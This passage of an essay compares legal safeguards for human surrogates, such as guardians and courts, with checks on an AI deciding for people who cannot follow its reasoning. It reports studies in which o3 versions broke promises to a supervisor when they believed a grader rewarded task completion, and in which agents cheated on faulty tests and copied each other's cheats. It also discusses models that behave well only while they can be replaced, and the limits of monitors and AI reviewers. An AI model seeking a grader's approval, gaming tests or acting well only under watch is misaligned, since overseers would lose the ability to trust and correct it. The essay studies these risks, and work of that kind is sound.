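The UN committee thinks such safeguards don't go far enough. Article 12 of the UN's disability convention gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them, for instance by signing a contract or consenting to surgery. The committee interprets the article to mean that governments may not take legal capacity away from a disabled person because she is bad at making decisions, and that they should replace guardianship with support.

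The committee objects to tests of understanding because authorities apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way and they assume that an examiner can accurately assess how someone's mind works. When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. It wants this standard to replace best interests for adults.

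The two standards differ most when a person's wishes are clear but dangerous. If the father insists on staying at home, English law allows the son to overrule him after taking that wish seriously. The committee would let the father stay, with as much support as he will accept, because people have a right to take risks and make mistakes. It would not want a court to treat his poor understanding of the danger as a reason to remove that right.

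A strong reply is that nobody can interpret the will of some people. In *Conroy*, the judges wrote that without adequate proof of the patient's wishes, it is "naive to pretend" that a surrogate's decision rests on self-determination. Joseph Saikewicz had never been able to form a view about chemotherapy, so a "best interpretation" of his will would have consisted largely of other people's opinions about what was good for him. Calling those opinions his will would also have made them harder to challenge, whereas a surrogate who relies on best interests admits that the judgment is their own.

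The committee can answer that such people are rarer than doctors suppose. It wants supporters to recognise unconventional communication, even if very few people understand it. On this view, Claire Conroy's moans and smiles expressed some of what she wanted. They suggest that she disliked being moved and liked having her hair combed, but they don't reveal whether she would have preferred death to the feeding tube. The committee's standard is better for questions that a person's words and behaviour can settle. Other questions require someone to judge what is good for the person, and whoever makes that judgment should say so.

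The committee's position would give an AI very little authority to choose between plans A and B. The committee holds that people have legal capacity simply because they are human, and they would still have it if nobody understood plan B. The objection about discrimination would be much weaker if the AI found that nobody understood the plan, because the AI would be treating everyone alike.

People have no will to interpret about plan B's unfamiliar goods, as the AI could point out, but they are not in Saikewicz's position. The AI can ask them whether they want to take a risk for a benefit they don't understand, which nobody could ask Saikewicz about his painful treatment. They can answer that they would rather not gamble, or would do so only if they could later withdraw. While they can give answers like these, the AI doesn't need a best-interests judgment to decide whether to take the risk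 for them.

### AI that aims to make people flourish

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes developing AI that follows instructions, avoids harm and also actively supports human flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character, close relationships and satisfaction with life. The group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, recognises the danger of paternalism, since a system could push users towards its hidden assumptions about the good life and present this as kindness.

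They answer that users and communities should choose the goals. They call it "consented guidance" when someone authorises a system to align her actions with her own longer-term aims, and "technocratic imposition" when others set or enforce those aims for her. A woman who asks an assistant to discourage her from gambling has consented to guidance, even if she is annoyed when it does so. Someone who only wants a system that follows instructions should be able to have one.

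This works well if people understand the goal. The gambler knows what she is trying to give up and can tell after six months whether the assistant has helped. But if people authorised an AI to help them flourish, and it concluded that they needed plan B's unfamiliar goods, the AI, rather than the people, would have decided most of what "flourish" meant. Laukkonen and colleagues also favour having many centres of oversight and letting communities adapt their systems. One town could then adopt plan B while another refused it, but only if the plan could be carried out town by town.

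A harder problem arises if the AI's help gradually changes the goals it is supposed to serve. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that even an AI that seeks no power for itself and understands people perfectly could leave them with fewer real choices. The paper tests this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. All four give the same reward in the long run, and their values drift at random. At each step, a simulated AI works out the best action, recommends it, and slightly raises that action's value.

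Each push was only 1/200 as strong as the random changes, yet after 10,000 steps the simulated person was choosing one action almost all the time. Roughly, if each random change has size 1, 10,000 of them typically move a value by about √10,000 = 100, because most cancel out. If every push goes to the same action, the pushes add up to 10,000 × 1/200 = 50. The total push grows in proportion to time, while the random movement grows only with the square root of time.

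The simulated person also received much more reward with the AI than without it, so the result would count as a success if welfare were the only measure. The simulation is not evidence that real assistants have this effect, because its designers built in the assumption that a recommendation makes an action more valuable, and because real people have more than four options and can get bored. But it shows that an AI could narrow people's choices without deceiving them or going against their current preferences.

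The paper proposes calculating people's ability to pursue different goals separately from reward, and penalising an AI for actions that reduce that ability. This resembles the duty to prefer the less restrictive option. One critic replied that people already value having good options, so an AI that learned human values properly would protect those options anyway. The paper's defenders answer that a system balancing many values might gradually trade this one away, and that people's values are flexible enough to shift along with the loss.

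A separate penalty seems a sensible precaution, though someone would have to decide which options are worth protecting, since some, such as dying from smallpox, are not. The UN committee offers a more practical measure. It wants support to build people's skills so that they can manage with less of it later if they wish. Researchers could test whether an AI does this by having people make familiar decisions without it before they start using it and again a year later.

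## Surrogates who serve themselves, and the rules on conflicts of interest

The three standards tell a surrogate how to choose for the patient, but they don't help if she is choosing for herself. Some surrogates steal, while others mean well but have a personal stake in the decision. The well-meaning ones can be harder to stop because they believe that what they want is also what the patient needs.

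### A kidney for a brother

In 1969 Ava Strunk of Kentucky had two sons in their late twenties. Tommy was dying of kidney disease, and the machine keeping him alive could not do so for much longer. Jerry, who had an IQ of about 35, lived in a state institution, and she was his guardian. Doctors found no suitable donor in the rest of the family, then tested Jerry, who was an excellent match. He could not consent to giving up a kidney, so his mother asked a court to permit it.

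The Court of Appeals of Kentucky allowed the operation in *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969) by four votes to three. The majority relied on *Ex parte Whitbread*, the English case about a lunatic's surplus income, and held that a court's power to act for an incapacitated person covers his body as well as his money. It also accepted a finding that the transplant would be good for Jerry himself. A psychiatrist had testified that Tommy's death would have "an extremely traumatic effect upon him". The state's mental health department reported that Jerry modelled himself on Tommy, kept asking when he would visit and, without him, would have nobody close once their parents died. The court weighed this against the risk to a healthy donor, which was, by one estimate, 0.05% from the surgery and 0.07% from living with a single kidney afterwards.

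Judge Steinfeld, dissenting, called the family's motives "beyond reproach". But he thought opinions about psychological trauma were "at best most nebulous", and he pointed out that Tommy's body might reject the kidney. Doctors could also have used a less compatible donor or a kidney from someone who had died, though with worse odds. He would have required conclusive proof that Jerry would benefit significantly. His claim that losing a close relative has no major impact on a six-year-old, the mental age the court gave Jerry, is hard to take seriously. But he was right that the decision rested on a forecast. Nobody knew how badly Jerry would take his brother's death, and if Tommy lived, nobody could ever check the prediction. Everyone in the family also had an overwhelming reason to expect the worst.

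A court had to decide because the judges thought that a guardian like Ava Strunk could not agree to such surgery unless the patient's own life was in danger. Jerry also had a separate representative, who throughout the case disputed the state's power to authorise the transplant. Another court later refused a similar request. LexPlug's *In Re Guardianship of Pescinski*, a case summary, reports that the judges found no evidence that giving his sister a kidney would serve any of Richard Pescinski's interests, and declined to follow the Kentucky court's use of substituted judgment.

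### School fees for a brother

An English judge accepted a similar argument about money in 2015. According to WTLR's *Ross v A* (2016), an 18-year-old woman with cerebral palsy and severe intellectual impairment had received £5 million for clinical negligence at a hospital. She lived with her parents and siblings. David Ross, a professional with 25 years' experience, was her guardian for financial matters. The parents wanted to send her brother to an independent school, and Ross asked the Court of Protection, which decides such cases, to let him pay the fees of about £17,000 a year from her award. He began paying them while he waited for a hearing.

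The Official Solicitor, who represented the young woman, opposed the payments and argued that Ross should reimburse her, but the judge, Denzil Lush, approved them. Lush said that such families depend on the award just as the injured person depends on the family, so her interests were social and emotional as well as financial. The law firm Wrigleys quotes a concern that moving the brother elsewhere would "make the task of caring for A more difficult".

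This reasoning could justify almost any gift to a carer, and Lush warned that his judgment was not a precedent for paying other siblings' fees. He had also dealt with an earlier Court of Protection case, *KGS v JDS* (2012), in which a young man's parents were to receive a gift from his damages award. Wrigleys notes that the motive was tax planning and that the court did not allow the gift. A family's gain can be good for the represented person, but someone has to check that that person's benefit is the real reason for it.

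Ross was also better placed than Ava Strunk to make that judgment, because the brother was not his child. 39 Essex's *David Ross v A* (2015) explains that courts normally appoint professionals to manage such awards in order to avoid conflicts of interest and "hidden agendas". Lush thought that when an experienced professional has gone through the best-interests checklist, a court should be reluctant to interfere with the decision unless it is plainly wrong. That deference makes sense for someone with nothing to gain, but would make much less sense for a parent, or for a company whose AI recommended spending people's money on the company.

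### Theft by guardians

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, examined 20 cases in which courts or regulators had found guardians guilty or liable. Its report, *Guardianships* (2010), found that the guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people. One guardian, a former taxi driver in Missouri, embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. County workers found the man living in the guardian's filthy basement, wearing a nappy and an old shirt.

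In six of the 20 cases, courts had failed to screen the guardian properly, and in 12 they had failed to supervise the guardian afterwards. GAO's investigators also applied for guardian certification in four states using two fictitious applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. The applicants got certificates or met the requirements in all four. GAO had deliberately picked states without fingerprint checks or long training courses, and it chose the 20 cases because they involved abuse, so neither the test nor the cases show how common abuse is. Six years later, in *Elder Abuse* (2016), GAO still could not say how common it was, because many courts lacked basic figures on guardianship. Court officials and other experts told GAO that financial exploitation seemed to be one of the most common kinds of abuse.

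Relatives who act as surrogates sometimes steal too. In August 2026 a federal jury convicted a Maryland woman whom a court had made co-guardian of her grandmother. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026), she and her father took over $100,000 from the grandmother's bank accounts and more than $21,000 in benefits. She spent the money on jewellery, designer shoes and football tickets. Choosing one's own surrogate does not guarantee that they will act in one's interest either. The legal blog suesspiciousminds describes an 87-year-old Englishwoman who had appointed her son to manage her money. He withdrew £117,289 for "out of pocket expenses" and left her care-home fees unpaid.

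### Surrogates who want the last word

Even surrogates who take nothing for themselves may want to keep control of the decision. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), Howard, Rivlin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 would support the idea of a preference predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. But the great majority said that the surrogate should decide whether to use it and what to do with its prediction. One said that whatever the software recommended, "it's still the loved one's decision". Several said they would choose what they thought best for the patient, even if the patient would have chosen something else.

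Patients tend to disagree. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred whichever method predicted their choices more accurately, even over methods that would spare their families stress. The surrogates' view is understandable, since they carry the responsibility and think authority should go with it. Some also feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny people expensive care. They saw the hospital's conflict of interest clearly, but worried less that their own views might displace the patient's, for example through projection.

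Howard and colleagues suggest that patients could say in an advance directive how they want others to decide, including whether to use a predictor. This would be useful for AI as well. Developers who have spent years building a system, and who take the blame when it fails, may come to feel that they have earned the final say.

### What the rules assume about a surrogate

Legislators and courts have several rules against self-interest, and each relies on some fact about human surrogates that may not hold for an AI.

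Under the Hawaii State Legislature's bill, someone who owns, runs or works for a care home cannot be the appointed surrogate of a patient who lives there and has lost capacity. The home earns money while the patient stays, and a nurse who moved her out might risk his job. The rule assumes that a conflict of interest can be identified from a person's position before he makes any decision. It exempts staff who are also the patient's relatives or partner, presumably because their affection for the patient, or the patient's trust in them, is supposed to outweigh their interest in their pay.

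The bill also adds the home's owners and staff to the people who may not witness a resident's signature when she appoints a surrogate. The witness rule makes sense if the danger is pressure at the moment of signing and an outsider in the room would notice it. But a witness can do little about a son who has spent two years persuading his mother that nobody else cares about her.

Bans on self-dealing prevent a guardian from, say, selling herself the patient's house. They are designed for gains that come from a particular transaction, which the guardian must either avoid or take to a judge. In a 2019 case in the English Court of Protection, for example, a man was the sole guardian of his sibling's property, and the court had to decide whether to approve gifts already made from it and authorise further ones. Ava Strunk's interest was harder to cover with such a rule, because she received no money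 or property from Jerry but stood to gain her other son's life.

Financial accounts can reveal abuses that these rules miss. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) lists the specific duties that loyalty and care involve in different professions. Trustees, for instance, must keep records, report to the people they serve, incur only reasonable costs, and never mix trust property with their own. These duties rest on the assumption that dishonesty leaves traces that someone reading the accounts will recognise. Some courts look for red flags such as unusually high fees or spending on cars and restaurants. A judge who reads the accounts can question why a patient living in a basement has bought a Hummer without knowing anything about Alzheimer's disease.

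Courts can also require a bond, which is an insurer's guarantee to repay the represented person if the guardian steals. A bond only helps with losses that money can repair, such as a stolen pension, and not with a loss like Jerry Strunk's kidney.

As a last resort, a court can remove the surrogate. In an English case described in a 2016 judgment on the legal database BAILII, an official called the Public Guardian asked the court to cancel two powers of attorney and appoint a professional from an approved panel. Five months later, a judge was still giving directions for the final hearing. Removal works only if someone notices the misconduct, the patient can safely wait for a hearing, and a better surrogate is available.

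### The developer's interest

A developer whose AI chooses between plans A and B would be in much the same position as the care home. The developer might earn money from running plan B, or lose its customers if plan B made its products unnecessary. Whichever plan the AI chose, competitors would find it very hard to displace a company whose AI had made such a decision for everyone.

In the scoring example, a small bias could be enough to change the AI's choice. Plan B wins if the informed weight on the familiar good is below about 0.57. Suppose the evidence fits any figure from 0.5 to 0.6. If the developer stood to profit from plan B, its AI would only have to favour the lower half of that range to choose it. Nobody could show that the estimate was dishonest, because the AI would be guessing, much as the Strunk family had to guess about Jerry's grief.

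The duty of loyalty is well suited to this problem in one respect, because unlike most other safeguards, it doesn't require anyone to judge the decision itself. Lange points out that a fiduciary with a conflict of interest is in breach whether or not anyone suffers. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from has done wrong even if the business succeeds, because no one can rely on her judgment. People could therefore establish that a developer owned part of plan B, and object to that, without understanding plan B.

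Fiduciary law ranks the remedies for a conflict of interest, and Lange applies this ranking to companies that make AI assistants. A developer must eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise, it must prevent the conflict from affecting its judgment. If that is impossible too, it must stop the activity.

To judge which remedy a developer needs, Lange distinguishes between the signals it might use in training. Measures of whether users benefit create no conflict. Satisfaction scores are a poor guide to people's interests, but using them is mainly a problem of competence, unless the developer knows how they mislead and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. A developer does have a conflict when it trains a system to keep people using it because their use brings in money.

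To neutralise the conflict of interest, Lange proposes separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design how the system treats users. He also proposes independent reviews of training, records of why the company made each choice, and named people who are accountable. He doubts that these measures are enough at present. A financial adviser's firm can try to keep her commission separate from her advice, but in an assistant trained to increase engagement, the company's interest has helped to form the advice itself. Lange concludes that if developers cannot separate the two, they must stop. He also warns that companies might adopt the reviews and committees and declare themselves loyal without resolving the conflict.

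Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes a similar standard for AI systems that people talk to. These systems have no such duty now, so one could favour an advertiser without the user knowing. Under Erickson's proposal, they would have to disclose a conflict, eliminate it, or refuse to advise. If payday lenders had funded a platform, its assistant would have to say so before discussing small-business loans. Engagement could remain a goal, but the user's interests would have to come first. Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by suggesting that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

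Disclosure is the weakest of these remedies when people cannot understand the decision. A shopkeeper who hears about the payday lenders can compare interest rates elsewhere. But people who learned that a developer would profit from plan B would know to distrust its AI's recommendation without knowing whether to adjust it slightly or reverse it. Benthall and Shekman add that a system trained to maximise something like clicks can learn to obtain people's uninformed consent without anyone intending it. An AI trained to win approval for plan B might also learn to obtain consent this way.

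The other remedies work better because they apply to money and contracts. A developer could sell any stake it had in either plan and accept a fee that was the same whichever plan the AI chose. Auditors could check its accounts, and a bond could at least cover losses that money can repair. The developer's market position would be harder to deal with. A rule might require it to hand the role to another company after a few years, but the decision might be irreversible by then.

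Developers could respond with an argument like the one in *Ross v A*, that what is good for the company is good for the people who depend on its AI, because a capable AI depends on a profitable company. There is some truth in this, as there was in the family's case for the school fees. But the family's case was examined by an independent guardian and a judge, who could both understand what a school was. A developer making the same argument about plan B would be asking people to accept its own account of how they benefit.

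### A goal that came from training

The AI might also have an interest of its own that the developer neither shares nor knows about. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. They want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model's behavior looks the same in either case.

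Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these two preferences. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a model may disbelieve such claims in a prompt or suspect a test.

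Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually kept its word when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and usually broke it when it believed that only OpenAI, its developer, did. The documents told it that the two wanted different things, so it can't have broken its word on the assumption that OpenAI wanted whatever the grader wanted. The researchers saw a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style. Over the run, the grader's preferences tended to gain influence relative to those of users and of OpenAI's leadership,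 while the influence of users relative to leadership changed much less.

This is good evidence that training can produce such a tendency, but it does not measure how strong the tendency is in models that people use, which also go through safety training. The method also has side effects. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its usual rate, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. But on short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whether the researchers had trained each model to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership.

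The human equivalent would be a daughter who cared only about the ethics committee's approval. She would treat her mother well while the committee was watching and knew what to look for. Højmark and colleagues' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), makes the same point about a model that keeps its promises because it infers that someone is grading its honesty. Its good behaviour might not last once it realised that nobody was. With plan B, graders could watch the AI but could not tell a good decision from one that merely looked good, and an AI that cared only about their approval would aim for whatever looked good to them.

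The rules for human surrogates would do little to control an interest like this. An AI can have one without owning anything or being paid, so requiring accounts and banning self-dealing would not expose or prevent the conflict, and a bond would punish only the developer. People also could not rely on the AI to disclose its goal. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

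The threat of removal might make things worse. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Their measurements do not separate the two. A model protecting another goal would have a strong reason to behave well while people could still replace it, but would lose that reason once they could not. Dishonest guardians also behave well while someone is checking, but a court can usually still remove them when it discovers their dishonesty.

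### When every candidate has a conflicted maker

Disqualification is the simplest rule against self-interest, and it works in hospitals because there is nearly always someone else who can serve. If a nurse at the patient's nursing home cannot be the surrogate, the patient's niece or a court-appointed professional can. The professional may know far less about the patient than the nurse does, but the law accepts this loss of knowledge for the sake of loyalty.

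Applying the same strict rule to plan B might leave nobody to make the decision. Only the most capable AI systems could compare the plans, and the rule would disqualify all of them because each would have a maker with something to gain or lose. Disqualifying them would not be neutral, because plan A has hidden risks too, and a developer whose business depended on plan A would welcome that result. Lange's last remedy, stopping the activity, has the same drawback. A company can safely stop selling an assistant that flatters people, but stopping work on a decision can settle it by default.

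Moving the AI to a public body or a charity would remove the shareholders, but governments have their own reasons to prefer one plan to another, and a charity may be attached to its founders' ideals. The move also would not change a goal the AI learned in training. Competing companies may train their models in similar ways, so models with different owners could have learned the same habit of pleasing graders.

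The care-home rule's exception for relatives suggests that it would be more workable to tolerate some conflicts and disqualify candidates for the worst ones. A financial stake in either plan should disqualify a developer, because it is easy to detect and the developer can sell it. People would have to tolerate a developer's general wish to stay in business, since every candidate's developer has it. They could use tests like those of Højmark and colleagues to compare how far the models themselves side with a grader, and reject those that do so most. But the tests covered coding and honesty, and a model that scored well on them might behave differently when choosing how everyone would live. Højmark and colleagues also found that when a prompt sets a grader against users, models sometimes recognise it as a test and give the answer they think the testers want.

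Disqualification is also easier to apply if it covers only the final choice. A care-home nurse who cannot be a patient's surrogate can still tell the patient's niece how her aunt sleeps and what upsets her. Similarly, an AI with a conflict of interest could explain what it can, estimate risks and answer questions, as an expert does for clients, while people kept the power to refuse. The AI would still have a great deal of influence, because people would rely on estimates that favoured someone's interests, but the developer would at least have to persuade them before it could gain anything from plan B.

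## Who can check the decision when no person can follow it

Even a surrogate with nothing to gain can decide badly. The law therefore lets outsiders challenge a surrogate's decision, which they can usually understand even though the patient cannot.

### How outsiders review a surrogate

Under the Hawaii State Legislature's bill, a decision by an appointed or default surrogate takes effect without a court's approval. If the stroke patient's daughter asks for the ventilator to be switched off, the doctors can normally go ahead. But the hospital, other relatives and anyone with a continuing personal or professional relationship with her mother can take the matter to a family court. The judge can block the decision if it breaches the daughter's duties, or stop her from deciding at all if she won't carry out those duties or endangers her mother. Under the bill, arguing for an end to treatment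 is not by itself evidence that she is endangering her mother.

The same people can ask the court to review the finding that the patient lacks capacity. The judge may appoint someone to represent the patient, and can confirm the finding only on clear and convincing evidence. That means something like "highly probable", though courts don't put a number on it. The English standard is the one used in ordinary civil cases, "more likely than not". If a judge thought it 60% likely that a patient lacked capacity, the patient would lose the right to make the decision under the English standard but keep it under the American one. The stricter standard means fewer capable people lose the right to choose, but it also leaves more incapacitated people free to make harmful choices.

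A high standard of proof is useful only if the judge has evidence to weigh. In a case about a gangrenous leg, the judge can question two surgeons. If the AI were the only source of evidence about plan B's effects, the judge could be no more confident in the plan than in the AI.

Patients without family or friends may have nobody to challenge a decision made for them. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, the health service must normally appoint an independent advocate when it proposes serious treatment, or a long stay in a hospital or care home, and there is nobody to consult except paid carers. The advocate can meet the patient in private, read her records, try to find out what she wants, and ask for another medical opinion. The hospital must consider the advocate's report but doesn't have to follow it, and the advocate can then challenge the decision.

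An advocate for the people facing plans A and B could do much of this checking by reporting what people feared and whether the AI had listened to them. But any second opinion on plan B's unfamiliar goods would have to come from another AI.

Some decisions go to a judge even when nobody has complained. Ava Strunk needed a court's approval to consent to the removal of Jerry's kidney, and under the Hawaii bill a guardian needs an express court order to override a patient's advance directive. In England, doctors used to seek a court's approval before withdrawing tube feeding from a patient in a vegetative state, even if the family agreed. In *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that they need not do so if they have followed the law and professional guidance and everyone agrees. Disputed or finely balanced cases should still go to a judge. This arrangement relies on doctors and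 relatives to notice when something is wrong. People might well disagree about plan B, but that would not show that any of them had found a fault in it.

Other reviews happen on a schedule. Under the main English scheme for people confined in hospitals and care homes, an authorisation lasts at most a year, and a longer confinement needs a new one. By then the person may have recovered, or a less restrictive arrangement may have become possible.

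### Which checks depend on understanding

A judge can overrule the daughter because the judge can learn what she knows about ventilators, but no judge could learn enough about plan B to overrule the AI in the same way. The table sorts the safeguards by whether they require the reviewer to understand the decision.

| Safeguard | What the reviewer has to recognise | Must the reviewer understand the decision? |
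|---|---|---|
| Judging the merits | Which option is better for the represented person | Yes |
| Reviewing a finding of incapacity | Whether the person has grasped the facts | Yes |
| Independent advocate | What the person wants and whether anyone listened | Only to argue for a different option |
| Disqualification | Who stands to gain | No |
| Time limit | That the date has passed | No, until someone seeks a renewal |
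| Forbidden class of action | That an act belongs to the class | Depends on the class |
| Reversible steps | That the earlier state can return | Partly |
| Power to stop | That the AI has stopped | Not to use the power, but to use it well |

Disqualifying the decision-maker is the check that requires the least understanding, and even some incapacitated patients can do it. The Hawaii bill lets a patient rule out a relative as her default surrogate with a few words or a gesture. She needs only as much understanding as she would to appoint a surrogate, so she can do this even if she cannot follow any of her treatment options. A population could dismiss an AI in a similar way, but it might dismiss an honest one for bringing bad news, and it would find the replacement just as hard to judge.

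### Dates, prohibitions and reversible steps

Anyone can tell when a time limit has expired. Under the Hawaii bill, an appointed or default surrogate can agree to a patient's voluntary admission to a mental health facility only if the patient authorised this in a written directive, and then for no more than thirty days. Nobody has to understand the patient's illness to count the days, but someone does have to understand it to decide whether she should stay longer. Similarly, if an AI's authority expired after five years, people would have to decide whether to renew it without knowing how well the AI had used it. They could at least make the authority lapse unless they vote to renew it. A deadline also doesn't undo changes the AI has already made, and the AI could carry out most of plan B in the first year.

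Rost gives a Roman example of a time limit that worked. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he was only somewhat more capable than the people around him, and he had to keep living among them. Rost points out that such limits weaken when a ruler no longer faces those pressures, and an AI might never face them.

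Prohibitions are easiest to enforce when they name an act that people can recognise. Under the English Act, nobody may vote, or consent to marriage or sex, on behalf of a person who lacks the capacity to do so. Legislators could apply the voting rule to AI almost unchanged, so that an AI could never cast anyone's vote, even if it could predict that vote perfectly.

Exceptions make prohibitions harder to apply. The Hawaii bill generally bars appointed and default surrogates from having a ventilator or feeding tube withdrawn from a person with a long-term disability who routinely uses it and has never objected to it. A reviewer can check whether a patient has used a ventilator for years without judging whether her life is worth living. But the bill makes an exception for a patient whose health has declined severely and who is not expected to recover, unless she has indicated that she wants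 the treatment. To apply that exception, the reviewer needs a prognosis. Similarly, if a prohibition on an AI had an exception for emergencies, someone would have to understand the emergency to apply it.

An AI could also reach a forbidden result by steps that are each allowed. If people forbid it to change their values with drugs, it might get much the same effect by adjusting school lessons, prices and the news people see, and no single adjustment would look like a breach. To detect this, a reviewer would have to understand how the adjustments worked together.

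Even people who understand a proposal can struggle to keep to a narrow question about it. Rost describes a European Union procedure that lets national parliaments object when a draft law deals with something countries could handle themselves. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a draft on the right to collective action, such as strikes, but their objections were mostly about whether the law was a good idea. The European Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so because the draft lacked political support. Reviewers who may only ask whether an AI has exceeded its powers could likewise start judging plan B itself, which they are not equipped to do.

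Reversibility is the hardest of these properties to recognise, because knowing that a step can be undone requires knowing what it changes. Doctors who put a patient on a ventilator for a week know roughly what that does to her body, so they know what stopping will and won't restore. If a town tried plan B for a year, its people could confirm afterwards that their houses, savings and laws were back as before, but they couldn't check whether they had lost something they had no concept of. A successful reversal in one town also would not prove that a whole country could reverse the plan.

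Developers already use this distinction for dangers they understand better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from its models separately. For plan B, the AI would have to judge which steps are reversible, unless people treated every step as irreversible until someone had reversed it. This rule is sensible for small steps, but it would rule out any step that people could not try on a small scale first, including some that might prevent a disaster.

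### What a computer can verify

People can sometimes check a result without following how anyone reached it. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take about 197 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

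People can rely on such a proof without understanding its 17 million lines, but they have to confirm that the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof uses no hidden assumptions, and that the checking program works. Mathematicians could do this because they had understood the question for more than a century.

The same method fails when nobody who understands the subject examines what the computer has approved. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to put another AI result, the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in a plane, into Lean. In one, the automated system lacked some of the number theory it needed and filled the gap with placeholders, which the computer accepted even though they proved nothing. In the other, the team finished only by assuming the two deepest results instead of proving them. Mathematicians noticed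 both problems because they knew what the lines of code were supposed to mean.

A computer could check the arithmetic in the scoring example and prove that plan B scores higher than plan A whenever the weight on the familiar good is below 4/7, but it could not prove that 0.5 is the right weight or that plan B deserves 6 for the unfamiliar good. Park warns that a valid proof can rest on false premises or address a badly specified question. To prove that plan B is better for people, someone would first have to define "better" precisely enough for a computer. That definition would settle most of the choice, and people would have no way to tell whether it was right.

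Machine checking is more promising for the simpler safeguards. Park proposes that AI systems doing consequential reasoning should state the claims a decision depends on in a form that a computer can check. For example, an AI might prove that the software running plan B cannot continue past a certain date without a new authorisation from voters. People can understand that claim even if they can't follow its proof. But a proof about the software would not show that the equipment works as described, or that the AI has no other way to continue the plan.

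### AI systems as reviewers

If no person can judge the merits of a decision, another AI might be able to. How much protection it gives depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the deciding AI chooses the wrong plan in one case out of ten. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the first AI's and it misses one wrong choice in ten, one case in a hundred ends in an unnoticed mistake. If the reviewer was trained in much the same way and misses six wrong choices in ten, six cases in a hundred do. People couldn't tell which kind of reviewer they had by watching how the two systems judged plan B, because two systems that share a mistake agree just as readily as two that are right.

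AI systems can also lose their independence by seeing one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code anyway, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

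Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record, 59 still went on to cheat, although nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". The reviewer could recognise a cheat because the rule was clear and the evidence was in the code. With plan B, a reviewer would have no comparable rule for telling a bad decision from a good one.

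These experiments tested whether agents doing a task copy each other, not whether reviewers become more lenient after reading other reviewers' verdicts. They still give a reason to have each AI reviewer reach its own conclusion before seeing anyone else's. Using a new reviewer for each decision might also help. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat the first time, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

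The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and after seeing a cheat accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A model that is reliable in one test may not be reliable in another, and neither test involved a decision about how people should live.

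In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings had much less effect once the record showed the cheat as accepted, when 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

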